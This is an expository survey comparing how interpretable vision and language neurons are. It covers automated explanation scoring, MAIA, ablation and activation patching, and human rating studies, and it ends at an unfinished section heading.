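Because the drawings are standardised, other researchers can use them too. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used the same stimuli to identify the model's missing orientations. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used a similar method on the texture-contrast neurons, generating images with one pattern on each side. These neurons can also fire at texture changes that aren't the edge of an object, so "edge of an object" is the wrong label.

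Drawing a controlled series of pictures is much harder for neurons that respond to objects. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a program that does this work. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a model that reads images and text, to plan experiments and write the code for them. It can retrieve a neuron's 15 top photographs, create pictures from a description and edit existing ones. For example, it might put a bow tie on a pet and then on a child to test whether the neuron responds without the animal, or add antelope horns to a horse. It then uses the activations to plan the next experiment.

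To measure how well MAIA describes neurons, the researchers built 85 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Some responded to one thing, some to either of two unrelated things, and some to one thing only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges who were shown the correct descriptions preferred MAIA's to MILAN's 73% of the time. MILAN labels neurons from the photographs that activate them most, without running experiments. The judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of human experts using the same tools 53% of the time, but the experts had described only a quarter of the neurons, so this is essentially a tie.

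MAIA's descriptions of real neurons became less accurate when the researchers removed either the top photographs or the ability to create images. A better image generator improved the results, which suggests that image quality had limited MAIA's performance. The editing tool sometimes failed to follow instructions, and did better when told to replace a bow tie with a plain shirt than when told to remove it. MAIA was also prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from too few images. To reduce the bias, it could have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier experiments.

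Later systems have kept MAIA's basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lets its agent reuse results from earlier experiments more freely and work with newer models. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a MAIA-style agent 25 rounds to reach a conclusion and tells it to prefer experiments with one to three prompts or edits. Small experiments take little compute, but the agent needs to combine results across rounds and avoid settling on the first explanation that fits.

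### Is text easier to edit than images?

A single change is easier to make and check in text than in an image. Anyone can replace "fork" with "spoon", and the list of tokens shows exactly what changed. Turning a fork into a spoon in a photograph takes an image editor or a generative model, which may also alter the shadows, the plate or the hand. Even someone who inspects the result carefully can't be sure they have found every change that affects the network.

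Images are better than text for measuring how a neuron's response changes gradually, because meaning has no scale like a curve's angle. Some properties of text can be counted, such as how many times a word has appeared or how far apart two words are, and researchers could plot a language neuron's response to these much as they plot a vision neuron's response to angles. The advantage of images is also mostly limited to simple visual properties, since nobody can draw a smooth series of images from "dog" to "not a dog" that changes nothing else.

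A lack of ways to edit text is unlikely to be the reason language neurons are hard to interpret. Language researchers can make more precise edits than vision researchers can for most neurons in the later layers, where puzzling cases are common. But they lack a survey as complete as the one that made the evidence for curve detectors so convincing. A grid of drawn curves covers nearly every angle and a wide range of sizes, while a few dozen edited sentences cover a tiny part of the texts that might excite a neuron.

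### Why an edit does not reveal the neuron's effect

Editing the text can show that a neuron responds to a property of the text, but not that the model uses that response. Suppose replacing "Eiffel" stops a neuron from activating and also stops the model from predicting "Paris". The edit also changes the activations of thousands of other neurons, so the model might have stopped predicting "Paris" even if this neuron had stayed active.

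*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how a language model's behaviour changes during training, likewise notes that replacing a repeated name with a different one tests whether the model is sensitive to the repetition, but does not identify where or how the model uses it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats "this neuron activates on a concept" and "this neuron carries the concept's influence" as claims that need separate tests. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, apply this criticism to both MAIA and OpenAI's explanations, arguing that predicting activations well is not enough.

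To test the effect, someone has to change the neuron's activation directly. The instructions in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) require an AI agent to check each explanation by intervening inside the model. Edited text can still supply a realistic value for the neuron. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes an experiment that tests whether a neuron helps a model choose between singular and plural verbs. The researchers change the subject of a sentence from singular to plural and note the neuron's new activation. They then run the original sentence with the neuron held at that value. If the model now leans towards the plural verb, the neuron must be responsible, since the input is the same.

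## Scoring an explanation and checking what the neuron does

An explanation score measures how well a written description of a neuron predicts its activations. It gives researchers a number for comparing rival descriptions of a neuron, or the neurons of one layer with those of another. Editing a few sentences can convince a researcher that a neuron responds to cutlery, but it doesn't provide such a number. The standard way to compute the score comes from OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2, which used GPT-4 to write the descriptions and to test them.

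### Explain, simulate, compare

GPT-4 first writes a short description of the neuron. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 receives five of the excerpts that activate the neuron most, each 64 tokens long, with an activation next to each token. OpenAI replaced negative activations with zero and scaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10.

GPT-4 then receives the description and new excerpts, without their activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token. OpenAI calls this simulating the neuron. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the prediction is an average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gives each. If GPT-4 puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 3, the prediction is 6.

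Finally, a program computes the correlation between the real activations *a* and the predictions *p*, where ā and p̄ are their averages:

`r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)`

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and a score near 0 means they are useless. The usual test set has five excerpts that strongly excite the neuron and five random ones, and the program pools the tokens from all ten. OpenAI also computed scores on random excerpts alone, but many neurons activate so rarely that they may not activate at all in five random excerpts.

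Suppose a neuron responds strongly to forks and weakly to spoons, and GPT-4 has described it as responding to cutlery. With invented activations for the text "fork and spoon on plate", the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Real activation | Prediction | Real minus average | Prediction minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 8 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| and | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
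| spoon | 2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| plate | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The products add up to 50. The squares of the fourth column add up to 48 and those of the fifth to 86, so

`r = 50 / √(48 × 86) ≈ 0.78`

This is a high score for a description that is badly wrong about spoons. If the description were "forks" and the predictions were 9, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the score would be about 0.95. Doubling all the predictions would change neither score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

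### The scores of GPT-2 XL

OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The average score was 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to zero. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI found most of these not very interesting.

Some of the neurons that the project identified depend on context in subtle ways. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists one that activates on "together" only after "get", one for "had" in hypothetical statements, and one for breaks in a pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. The researchers found several such neurons by looking for cases that a lookup table of each token's average activation could not explain.

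Scores generally fell from the early layers to the later ones. They also fell sharply in larger language models, and OpenAI suspected that the later layers caused this drop.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron is hard to understand, because GPT-4 may have described it badly. People hired by OpenAI wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, although theirs also scored low in OpenAI's tests. The simulator may also lower the scores. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger models were better simulators but still did not match people at predicting activations from a description. The average of 0.151 therefore reflects weaknesses in GPT-4's explanations and in the simulator, as well as the difficulty of the neurons.

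OpenAI raised the scores by having GPT-4 revise its explanations after testing counterexamples, by using more capable explainers, and by training models with different activation functions. The wording of the prompt can matter too. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) found a prompt that worked clearly better than OpenAI's original when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, although the differences mostly disappeared with GPT-4.

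OpenAI improved scores much more by explaining directions instead of individual neurons. Starting from a random direction in layer 10, a program wrote an explanation, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated these steps. The final directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could therefore describe and simulate some directions in this layer well, which suggests that its limits at those tasks were not the only reason for the neurons' low scores. However, the program chose the directions for being easy to explain, so their scores don't show that the model uses them.

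### How a wrong description can score well

Descriptions that are too broad tend to score well. For example, the description "stop" scores well for a unit that responds only to "don't stop" or "can't stop". The top excerpts all contain "stop", and the random excerpts rarely contain it in other phrases, so the test set has almost no examples that would show the description is too broad.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give a similar example with numbers. A neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts includes it is about 0.5%, so a description that is wrong about half of what it covers would nearly always get a perfect score.

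The researchers therefore tested OpenAI's best descriptions on more demanding examples. They randomly chose 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. A second set of sentences contained text that had activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the description.

Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a neuron's description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, a higher explanation score did not predict a better result (correlation −0.1).

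The test's strict threshold explains little of the failure. The test counted any activation above zero, so a description of a neuron's strong responses could fail because the neuron also responds weakly to many other things. But letting a trained classifier choose the threshold raised F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, only from 0.56 to 0.60.

Some errors were hard to judge because the descriptions were vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". "Pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings, and a simulator can use either reading. Neuronpedia later modified OpenAI's program to prompt for shorter descriptions without such phrases.

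A description can also score well by listing several unrelated things. The description "cat faces and car fronts" could score highly for a neuron that responds to both, so a high score doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic.

### What to compare a score with

Whether 0.2 is a poor score depends on what score is possible without a description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 400 neurons from OpenAI's GPT-2 XL data. GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average. OpenAI's files list the five excerpts that activate each neuron most strongly first, so Chen predicted 1 for every token in those excerpts and 0 for every other token. This rule scored 0.227 and did better than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

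GPT-4 had not seen the order of the excerpts, so its score did not come from knowing that order. The result shows how much of a pooled score can come from predicting which excerpts activate the neuron, without identifying the words responsible. Chen recommends also reporting the correlation within excerpts, which was 0.143 for GPT-4.

A simple control is to shuffle the descriptions so that each neuron gets another neuron's description. A newer simulator that Chen tested scored 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 with shuffled ones. OpenAI's descriptions therefore contain information about individual neurons, even though the scores are low.

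The same precautions apply to tests that need less computation, which researchers mostly use on the features of sparse autoencoders. In detection, a language model judges whether an excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description. For 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, language models averaged 83.8% on fuzzing. Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code and found that answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked would score 97.9%, because the program had cut most of the activating excerpts so that the peak activation fell exactly in the middle. Such clues make the scores themselves nearly meaningless, though Chen did not find that they changed the ranking of features.

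*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes a test that also covers weaker activations. A language model reads the description and ranks three excerpts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the unit's range. Random guessing would get the full order right one time in six. In a trial with 80 artificial features, the researchers compared each correct description with a version that swapped the middle and high activations. The correct description scored higher on the new test for all 80 features, but for at most 22 on tests that check only whether a feature is active. For a neuron that responds to different things at different strengths, the new test is much more useful than a correlation dominated by the strongest examples.

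### Descriptions of newer models

In 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of a Meta model. Its neurons are gated, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and they described the two extremes separately. One neuron is strongly positive on phrases about the east, such as "the eastern sierra", and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

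For each list, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained on earlier winning descriptions wrote 25 candidates, and a simulator's scores were used to select the best. The simulator was a small Llama model trained to predict activations. Scores can differ widely between candidates. In an example with five candidates for one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments, including "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. The whole project cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron.

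The researchers compared the automatic descriptions with those a human expert wrote for 100 random neurons. The expert was one of the researchers, could see the simulator's scores and revise each description, and tried an average of three descriptions per neuron. On new excerpts, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 and the human ones 0.55.

The simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the automatic ones, so their style might have raised their scores. When the researchers used an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator, the scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones, a smaller gap than before. By this measure, automatic descriptions are therefore about as good as an expert's, at least when the expert spends under four minutes on each neuron.

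The improvement from 0.151 to 0.61 is weak evidence that Llama's neurons are easier to understand than GPT-2 XL's, because changing only the simulator moved the score by 0.23. Transluce also used 20 top excerpts and five random ones, while OpenAI used five of each. The pattern across layers differed too. Average scores fell until layer 11 and then rose again, so scores don't decline steadily with depth in all language models.

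Transluce wrote one description for each end of a neuron's range, which is a problem if the neuron has several meanings. NeuronScope splits descriptions into separate conditions, groups them, and writes one description per group. In each of up to five rounds, GPT-4o then receives the earlier attempts with their scores and proposes eight new ones. In four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average scores from 0.33–0.46 to 0.39–0.52.

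Liu and colleagues compared these scores only with scores from the same system without the extra rounds. Both versions split the descriptions into groups, so the comparison shows that revising descriptions helps, but not whether splitting them does. Some of the supposed meanings also overlap. Transluce described one neuron as responding to American college towns such as Corvallis and Rolla. NeuronScope gave it three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns with notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of one hypothesis, and the next step should be to test them against each other.

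Even a precise description of a unit may reveal nothing about what the model learned. Chen cites work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders for transformers with random weights produced features that did well on the usual automatic measures. This is probably because even a random network receives real text. If one of its units happens to respond to a common word, a language model can describe that unit accurately, although the network has learned nothing. High scores should therefore be compared with those of a random network before they are taken as evidence of learned concepts.

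### Scores for image neurons

Vision researchers can use the same procedure with a different simulator. Oikarinen and Weng proposed CLIP or a similar model, such as SigLIP, as the simulator. These models learn from captioned images to convert images and text into vectors in a shared space, so an image of a violin and the words "a violin" should have similar vectors. To simulate a neuron described as "violins", a program measures how well each image matches the description and uses the result as the predicted activation. It then correlates these predictions with the neuron's real activations.

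A shared space can also supply the description. CLIP-Dissect starts with a long list of words and picks the one whose match with each image in a set most closely follows the neuron's activations. This is quick, but it can choose only from the list. Using the same model to write and score a description is risky because, as Oikarinen and Weng warn, both steps can share a misunderstanding. If the model confuses violins with cellos, it may label a cello neuron "violin" and then score that label highly.

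People can check the simulator's predictions, though this costs more. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) started with SigLIP's predictions and updated them with human judgements. With three raters and 180 images per neuron, at about $2.20 per description, the researchers expected an error of around 20% in the correlation, compared with around 25% without SigLIP's predictions.

A score of 0.4 means different things for image and language neurons. The image score usually compares one number per photograph, so a description can score well without identifying which part of the picture matters. The language score compares one number per token, so predicting the activation one word off can lower it. The simulators also differ. CLIP may be much better at recognising violins than GPT-4 is at predicting the activations of a neuron that responds to hypothetical uses of "had", or much worse at telling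 apart curves at two angles. Oikarinen and Weng tested ordinary photographs from across a neuron's range of activations, while half of OpenAI's excerpts were chosen because they strongly activated the neuron.

A fairer comparison would use one image-and-text model as the simulator, predicting activations for both small image patches and tokens. Both tests would use the same proportions of strongly activating and random examples, and each score would be compared with the score for shuffled descriptions. Even then, a difference could reflect the simulator's skill with images or text, so people would need to make some of the predictions.

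### Which words a neuron promotes

All these scores concern what makes a neuron activate. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. OpenAI uses this example to explain why a description of a neuron's inputs doesn't show what the neuron does.

The quickest check of the output needs no text at all. At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix U turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability. A neuron with activation *a* adds *a* × w_out to the stream, so, leaving out the final normalisation, it directly adds

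`a × (U_t · w_out)`

to the logit of token *t*, where U_t is the row of U for that token. This calculation is called logit attribution. Suppose w_out is (0.5, −0.2), the row for "an" is (2, 1) and the row for "a" is (−1, 2). The dot products are 0.8 and −0.9. With an activation of 3, the neuron raises the logit of "an" by 2.4 and lowers that of "a" by 2.7, which makes "an" about 164 times more likely relative to "a" than it would otherwise be.

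Computing U · w_out for the whole vocabulary shows which tokens the neuron promotes and suppresses. The neuron in *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, promotes four forms of "an", with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. One reader suggested that this may happen simply because those tokens have similar vectors. If so, the four forms are not separate pieces of evidence about the neuron.

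Logit attribution is most useful in the last layers. An early neuron may add something to the residual stream that only later layers use, in which case its direct effect on the logits can be meaningless. For the full-stop neuron, the list might show capitalized words if the neuron helps predict them, but it would probably show nothing clear if the neuron were counting sentences. Logit attribution also doesn't show when the neuron activates. For a gated neuron, a negative activation reverses the list, so the tokens at the bottom matter as much as those at the top. Neuronpedia's modified explainer uses both kinds of evidence, but its instructions cover only the tokens that a unit promotes.

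### Removing or replacing an activation

Ablation measures a neuron's effect on the model's predictions through all the later layers. A researcher runs the model normally, runs it again with the neuron's activation fixed at zero or at its average, and compares the predicted probabilities. The average is often the better choice, because later layers may rely on a constant amount that the neuron usually adds, which setting the activation to zero would remove.

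OpenAI used ablation to develop a second explanation score. Let D(v) be the average difference between the model's normal output probabilities and those it produces when the neuron's activations are v. The score is

`1 − D(simulated activations) / D(average activation)`

If fixing the neuron at its average changes the output by 0.04 and using the simulated activations changes it by 0.01, the score is 0.75. This ablation score is a better test than correlation because it gives more weight to the activations that affect the model's predictions. OpenAI found that correlation gave reasonably similar results, and mostly used correlation because ablation took much more computation.

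A neuron can match its description and still have little effect in an ablation test. If it fires on one token in 100,000, its effect will disappear in an average over ordinary text, so a researcher should also measure the effect on the tokens where it fires. Other neurons may also carry the same information and compensate when the neuron is ablated. A large effect shows that the neuron matters, but it doesn't show what the neuron represents.

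Activation patching tests a more specific interpretation by replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on a different text. The experiment with singular and plural verbs used this method, keeping a neuron's value from the plural sentence. Huang and colleagues explain the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron alone does not control the answer.

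One study used patching to test whether OpenAI's descriptions could locate the neurons that a model uses for a task. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, naming capitals and choosing the tense of a verb. For each task, the study compared the effect of patching the neurons whose descriptions best matched the relevant idea, such as numbers or locations, with the effect of patching the same number of random neurons. The effects were similar in most tasks, and only the descriptions about numbers did better than chance.

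Choosing neurons by their measured activations worked much better. The researchers selected neurons that responded strongly to the relevant tokens in the test prompts and weakly to other tokens, and in the first layer the top 20% accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. This method had the advantage of using the test prompts, but the descriptions should at least have beaten random choice. Someone who wanted to edit the model's knowledge of capitals would have gained almost nothing from searching OpenAI's descriptions for "locations".

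The researchers found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's answer as predicted. The test is demanding because a neuron can contribute to an answer without being able to reverse it, and hundreds of neurons may represent the same location or verb tense. A neuron that strongly favours one word over a close alternative, such as "an" over "a", would be more likely to pass. As with text edits, the result is clearest when the two prompts have the same length and differ in only one token.

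## What has been measured in vision and in language

Comparisons of vision and language neurons rely mostly on two figures, which come from different tests. In the best-known language study, raters found a plausible meaning for about 35% of neurons. In the largest human study of image networks, about 80% of people's answers were correct. These figures don't show that image neurons are more than twice as interpretable, because a neuron that fails one test could easily pass the other.

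### Ratings of language neurons

The 35% comes from *Softmax Linear Units*, where Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary transformers with models that used the SoLU activation function. They trained both versions at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), and picked 60 neurons at random from each model. Three of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which version each came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, with stronger activations in darker red. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and passed it if one rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations.

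| Model size | Ordinary neurons that passed | SoLU neurons that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

For the four smaller sizes, the raters judged 240 neurons of each kind, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference of 25 percentage points. At 64 layers, the difference is only about five neurons in 60 and could easily be due to chance. The SoLU models also had an extra normalisation step. A 16-layer model with this step but an ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the other two, so the step probably accounts for some of the improvement.

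Both versions learned from the same kind of text and performed about equally well. A small change in design can therefore greatly change the share of neurons that people can understand at a glance, so language alone doesn't determine that share.

The result also depends on the rater. One rater passed about 20% of the ordinary neurons and the other two passed about 40%, but all three passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons. When they discussed this afterwards, the strict rater seemed less willing to ignore small activations. Elhage and colleagues later came to share some of this caution about judging neurons by their strongest activations, and no longer thought the measure was a good guide for designing models with readable neurons.

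Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) got a much higher figure in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by setting a more lenient task. They chose ten random neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, 160 in all. For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most and listed every pattern that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern.

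In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as sentence beginnings whose last word was "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more patterns concerned meaning. The examples for one neuron in layer 16 were all about television programmes but had no obvious word in common. Geva and colleagues checked this difference by deleting tokens from the top examples of another 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last token affected the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers, where a neuron depends less on one particular word.

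An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron is mixed evidence that each neuron has one meaning. If the patterns are unrelated, most of these neurons would fail the 80% rule, and the study would be compatible with a pass rate of 35%. But some patterns probably overlap, because a topic and a word common in that topic would count as two. Geva and colleagues reasoned that three random sentences in 25 would be unlikely to share a pattern, but they didn't test this by giving the students random pages. That check would have been useful because a study of BERT found convincing themes even for random directions.

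The pass rate was lower in a more recent test of a gated model. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), one rater read the top ten texts for each of 50 random neurons in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and found a clear pattern for 14 neurons, or 28%. Six of these responded to something superficial, such as a word or punctuation mark, and eight to a broader concept. With only 50 neurons tested, the true share in that layer could be from about 17% to 42%.

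The same rater, who did not know where each set of texts came from, found a clear pattern for only 15 of 50 sparse autoencoder features. These features are supposed to be more readable than neurons, so the rater may have been strict, or ten texts may have been too few. The study also counted only positive activations, although gated neurons can have negative ones too. In an automatic test, a language model described each unit and predicted when it would be active. The neurons scored 0.71, while units in a network with random weights scored 0.68, so most of that score doesn't depend on anything the neurons' network learned.

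### Tests of image neurons

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used Borowski and colleagues' test. Participants see nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more strongly, so guessing is right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine networks. The researchers kept the 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks, leaving answers from about 30 people for each unit.

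With photographs as the reference images, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million, but neither larger networks nor more training images improved accuracy on the task. The smallest and oldest network was InceptionV1 (called GoogLeNet in the study). Participants did worse on newer designs, including ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, although most differences between networks were too small to be statistically reliable.

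The 80% accuracy also came from an easy test, because the test images were again taken from the extremes of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme images. Accuracy dropped steeply when the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units people understood best in the easy version were often not the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

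The harder test might be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at the very top of its range and to another at the 99th percentile. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, with a smooth tail. This doesn't settle the matter, since a unit's meaning can change gradually along a smooth range. If it does, a label based on the unit's top nine photographs would not describe what the unit responds to at lower activations.

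Network Dissection is an older method that compares each unit with a list of named concepts. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe how Bau and others applied it to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify scenes. For each image, a program marks the region where the unit's activation is in the top 1% of its range. A second network marks the region occupied by each concept, such as "head" or "plane". The program then calculates

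`IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one region`

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If two regions each cover 100 pixels and share 40, their IoU is 40/160, or 0.25. The unit takes its label from the concept with the highest IoU.

Many units in the later layers matched objects or parts of objects, and their effects often fitted their labels. For example, when the researchers set a single "snow" unit to zero, the network's accuracy on ski resorts fell by 9 to 10%. In Huang and colleagues' patching tests, which were more demanding, no single language neuron changed the model's answer as predicted.

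Sparse probing, the method used in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, is the nearest language equivalent of Network Dissection. It trains a classifier to detect a chosen property, such as German text, from the activations of only one neuron or a few. In Feucht and Bau's summary of the results, some neurons in the middle layers responded to a single context, such as Python code, while some in the early layers responded to many unrelated phrases. Both methods look for neurons that match concepts on a chosen list. They cannot measure what share of neurons people would understand, because they miss clear neurons whose concepts are not on the list.

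### Seventy million image units

In a follow-up, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program so that they could test far more units. The program uses DreamSim, a model that rates the similarity of two images roughly as people do. For each test image, it calculates

`average similarity to the strong images − average similarity to the weak images`

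If this is 0.30 for one test image and −0.05 for the other, the program assigns the first image a higher probability, and the gap of 0.35 determines how much higher. A unit's score is the average probability the program assigns to the correct choice over 20 trials.

The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with people's scores for the same units. Noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect program to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick units it predicted would be very easy or very hard, and new participants found them so.

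They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Researchers who contrast language models with InceptionV1 are therefore using the most favourable of the 835 image networks, at least by this measure. Some other networks had a large group of units with scores just above 0.5, which means that the top images for each of those units had almost nothing visible in common.

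Image layers also contain directions that are easier to read than their neurons. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used a simpler similarity program on an early layer of a ResNet-50. Directions found by grouping similar activations had more consistent top images than single neurons, and the program predicted the directions' responses better at every level of difficulty. The program agreed only moderately with human judgements, and only in early layers. OpenAI found something similar in GPT-2 when it explained directions instead of neurons.

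### Why 35% and 80% cannot be compared

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) mentions a ResNet-50 unit that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. The nine photographs that activate it most strongly would probably include some of each, so a participant asked to choose between a new photograph of a boar and one of a beach would easily pick the boar. The unit could score close to 100% in the image test, but it would fail the language test because no single rule covers 80% of its examples.

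Participants in the image test don't need to name anything, so someone can match a bluish picture with other bluish pictures without learning anything about what the network detects. In the automated follow-up, an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour.

The image test is stricter in another respect, because it checks people's understanding on new examples. Raters in the language test could accept a rule that happened to fit the snippets, and no later step would catch the mistake.

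| | Language ratings | Image test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether one rule covers 80% of the strongest firings | Choose which of two new images excites the unit more |
| Examples shown | Strongest only | Strongest and weakest |
| Score without any understanding | Unknown | 50% |
| Unit with two clear meanings | Usually fails | Usually passes |
| Check on new examples | No | Yes |
| Main result | 35% of neurons pass | 80% of answers are correct |

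The two figures are also in different units. A score of 80% could mean that participants knew the answer in 60% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It could equally mean that the reference images gave a weak hint in every trial. Neither case implies that 80% of the network's units are readable. Nobody seems to have applied the 80% rule to a random sample of image neurons, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel left extending their test to language models for future work.

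### What image transformers add

InceptionV1 and GPT-2 differ in both architecture and type of input. A vision transformer, or ViT, helps separate the effects of these two differences. It cuts an image into small patches and processes each patch much as a language model processes a token. Its blocks also have the same two parts as a language model's, an attention layer and an MLP, as *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* explains. In their human study, Zimmermann and colleagues took ViT units from the MLP blocks, where a language model's neurons are.

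People did only somewhat worse on units from the two ViTs than on units from InceptionV1, which suggests that the transformer design alone isn't enough to make neurons unreadable. They also did somewhat worse on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, so the lower scores aren't specific to transformers. This is some evidence that the main difference in interpretability between InceptionV1 and language models, if there is one, comes from the data or the training task rather than the transformer design.

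The similar scores of the ViT and InceptionV1 are weak evidence about the effect of architecture, because units with several meanings can still score well on the image test. A ViT could have twice as many such units as InceptionV1 and still get a similar score. The ratings of SoLU neurons also show that smaller design choices affect interpretability a good deal. A better test of the architecture would apply the 80% rule to ViT neurons.

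### One model that handles both

The closest thing to a common test is a study of a model that takes both images and text as input. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA 1.5, in which a separate network turns an image into vectors that a language model can process alongside words. They ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the model and recorded each neuron's activation on every image patch and every word. Some neurons responded almost only to images, some almost only to text, and some to both, including one that responded to doughnuts in the picture and to words about doughnuts in the description.

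GPT-4o then wrote descriptions of 800 neurons of each kind, and the researchers scored them with OpenAI's correlation method.

| Neurons that respond to | Average score |
|---|---|
| Images | 0.160 |
| Text | 0.240 |
| Both | 0.235 |

Here the text neurons scored higher, contrary to what one would expect if language neurons were harder to interpret. But the text and image scores came from different simulators. For text, GPT-4o predicted a value from 0 to 10 for each token. It could not locate objects precisely enough to do the same for images, so the researchers used a program that outlines the object named in the description and predicts 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. Even a correct description would lose points if the neuron responded more strongly to a doughnut's icing than to its edge. The text was also unusually simple because it consisted of image descriptions.

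The choice of model also limits the result, because LLaVA's image neurons belong to a language model that learned to use images later and may have little in common with the neurons of an image classifier. Neurons that respond to both images and text would allow a fairer comparison. Xu and colleagues scored each of these neurons separately on image patches and on words, then averaged the two scores. Comparing the scores before averaging would keep the neuron and its description the same, but the simulator would still differ.

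### Does a larger model help?

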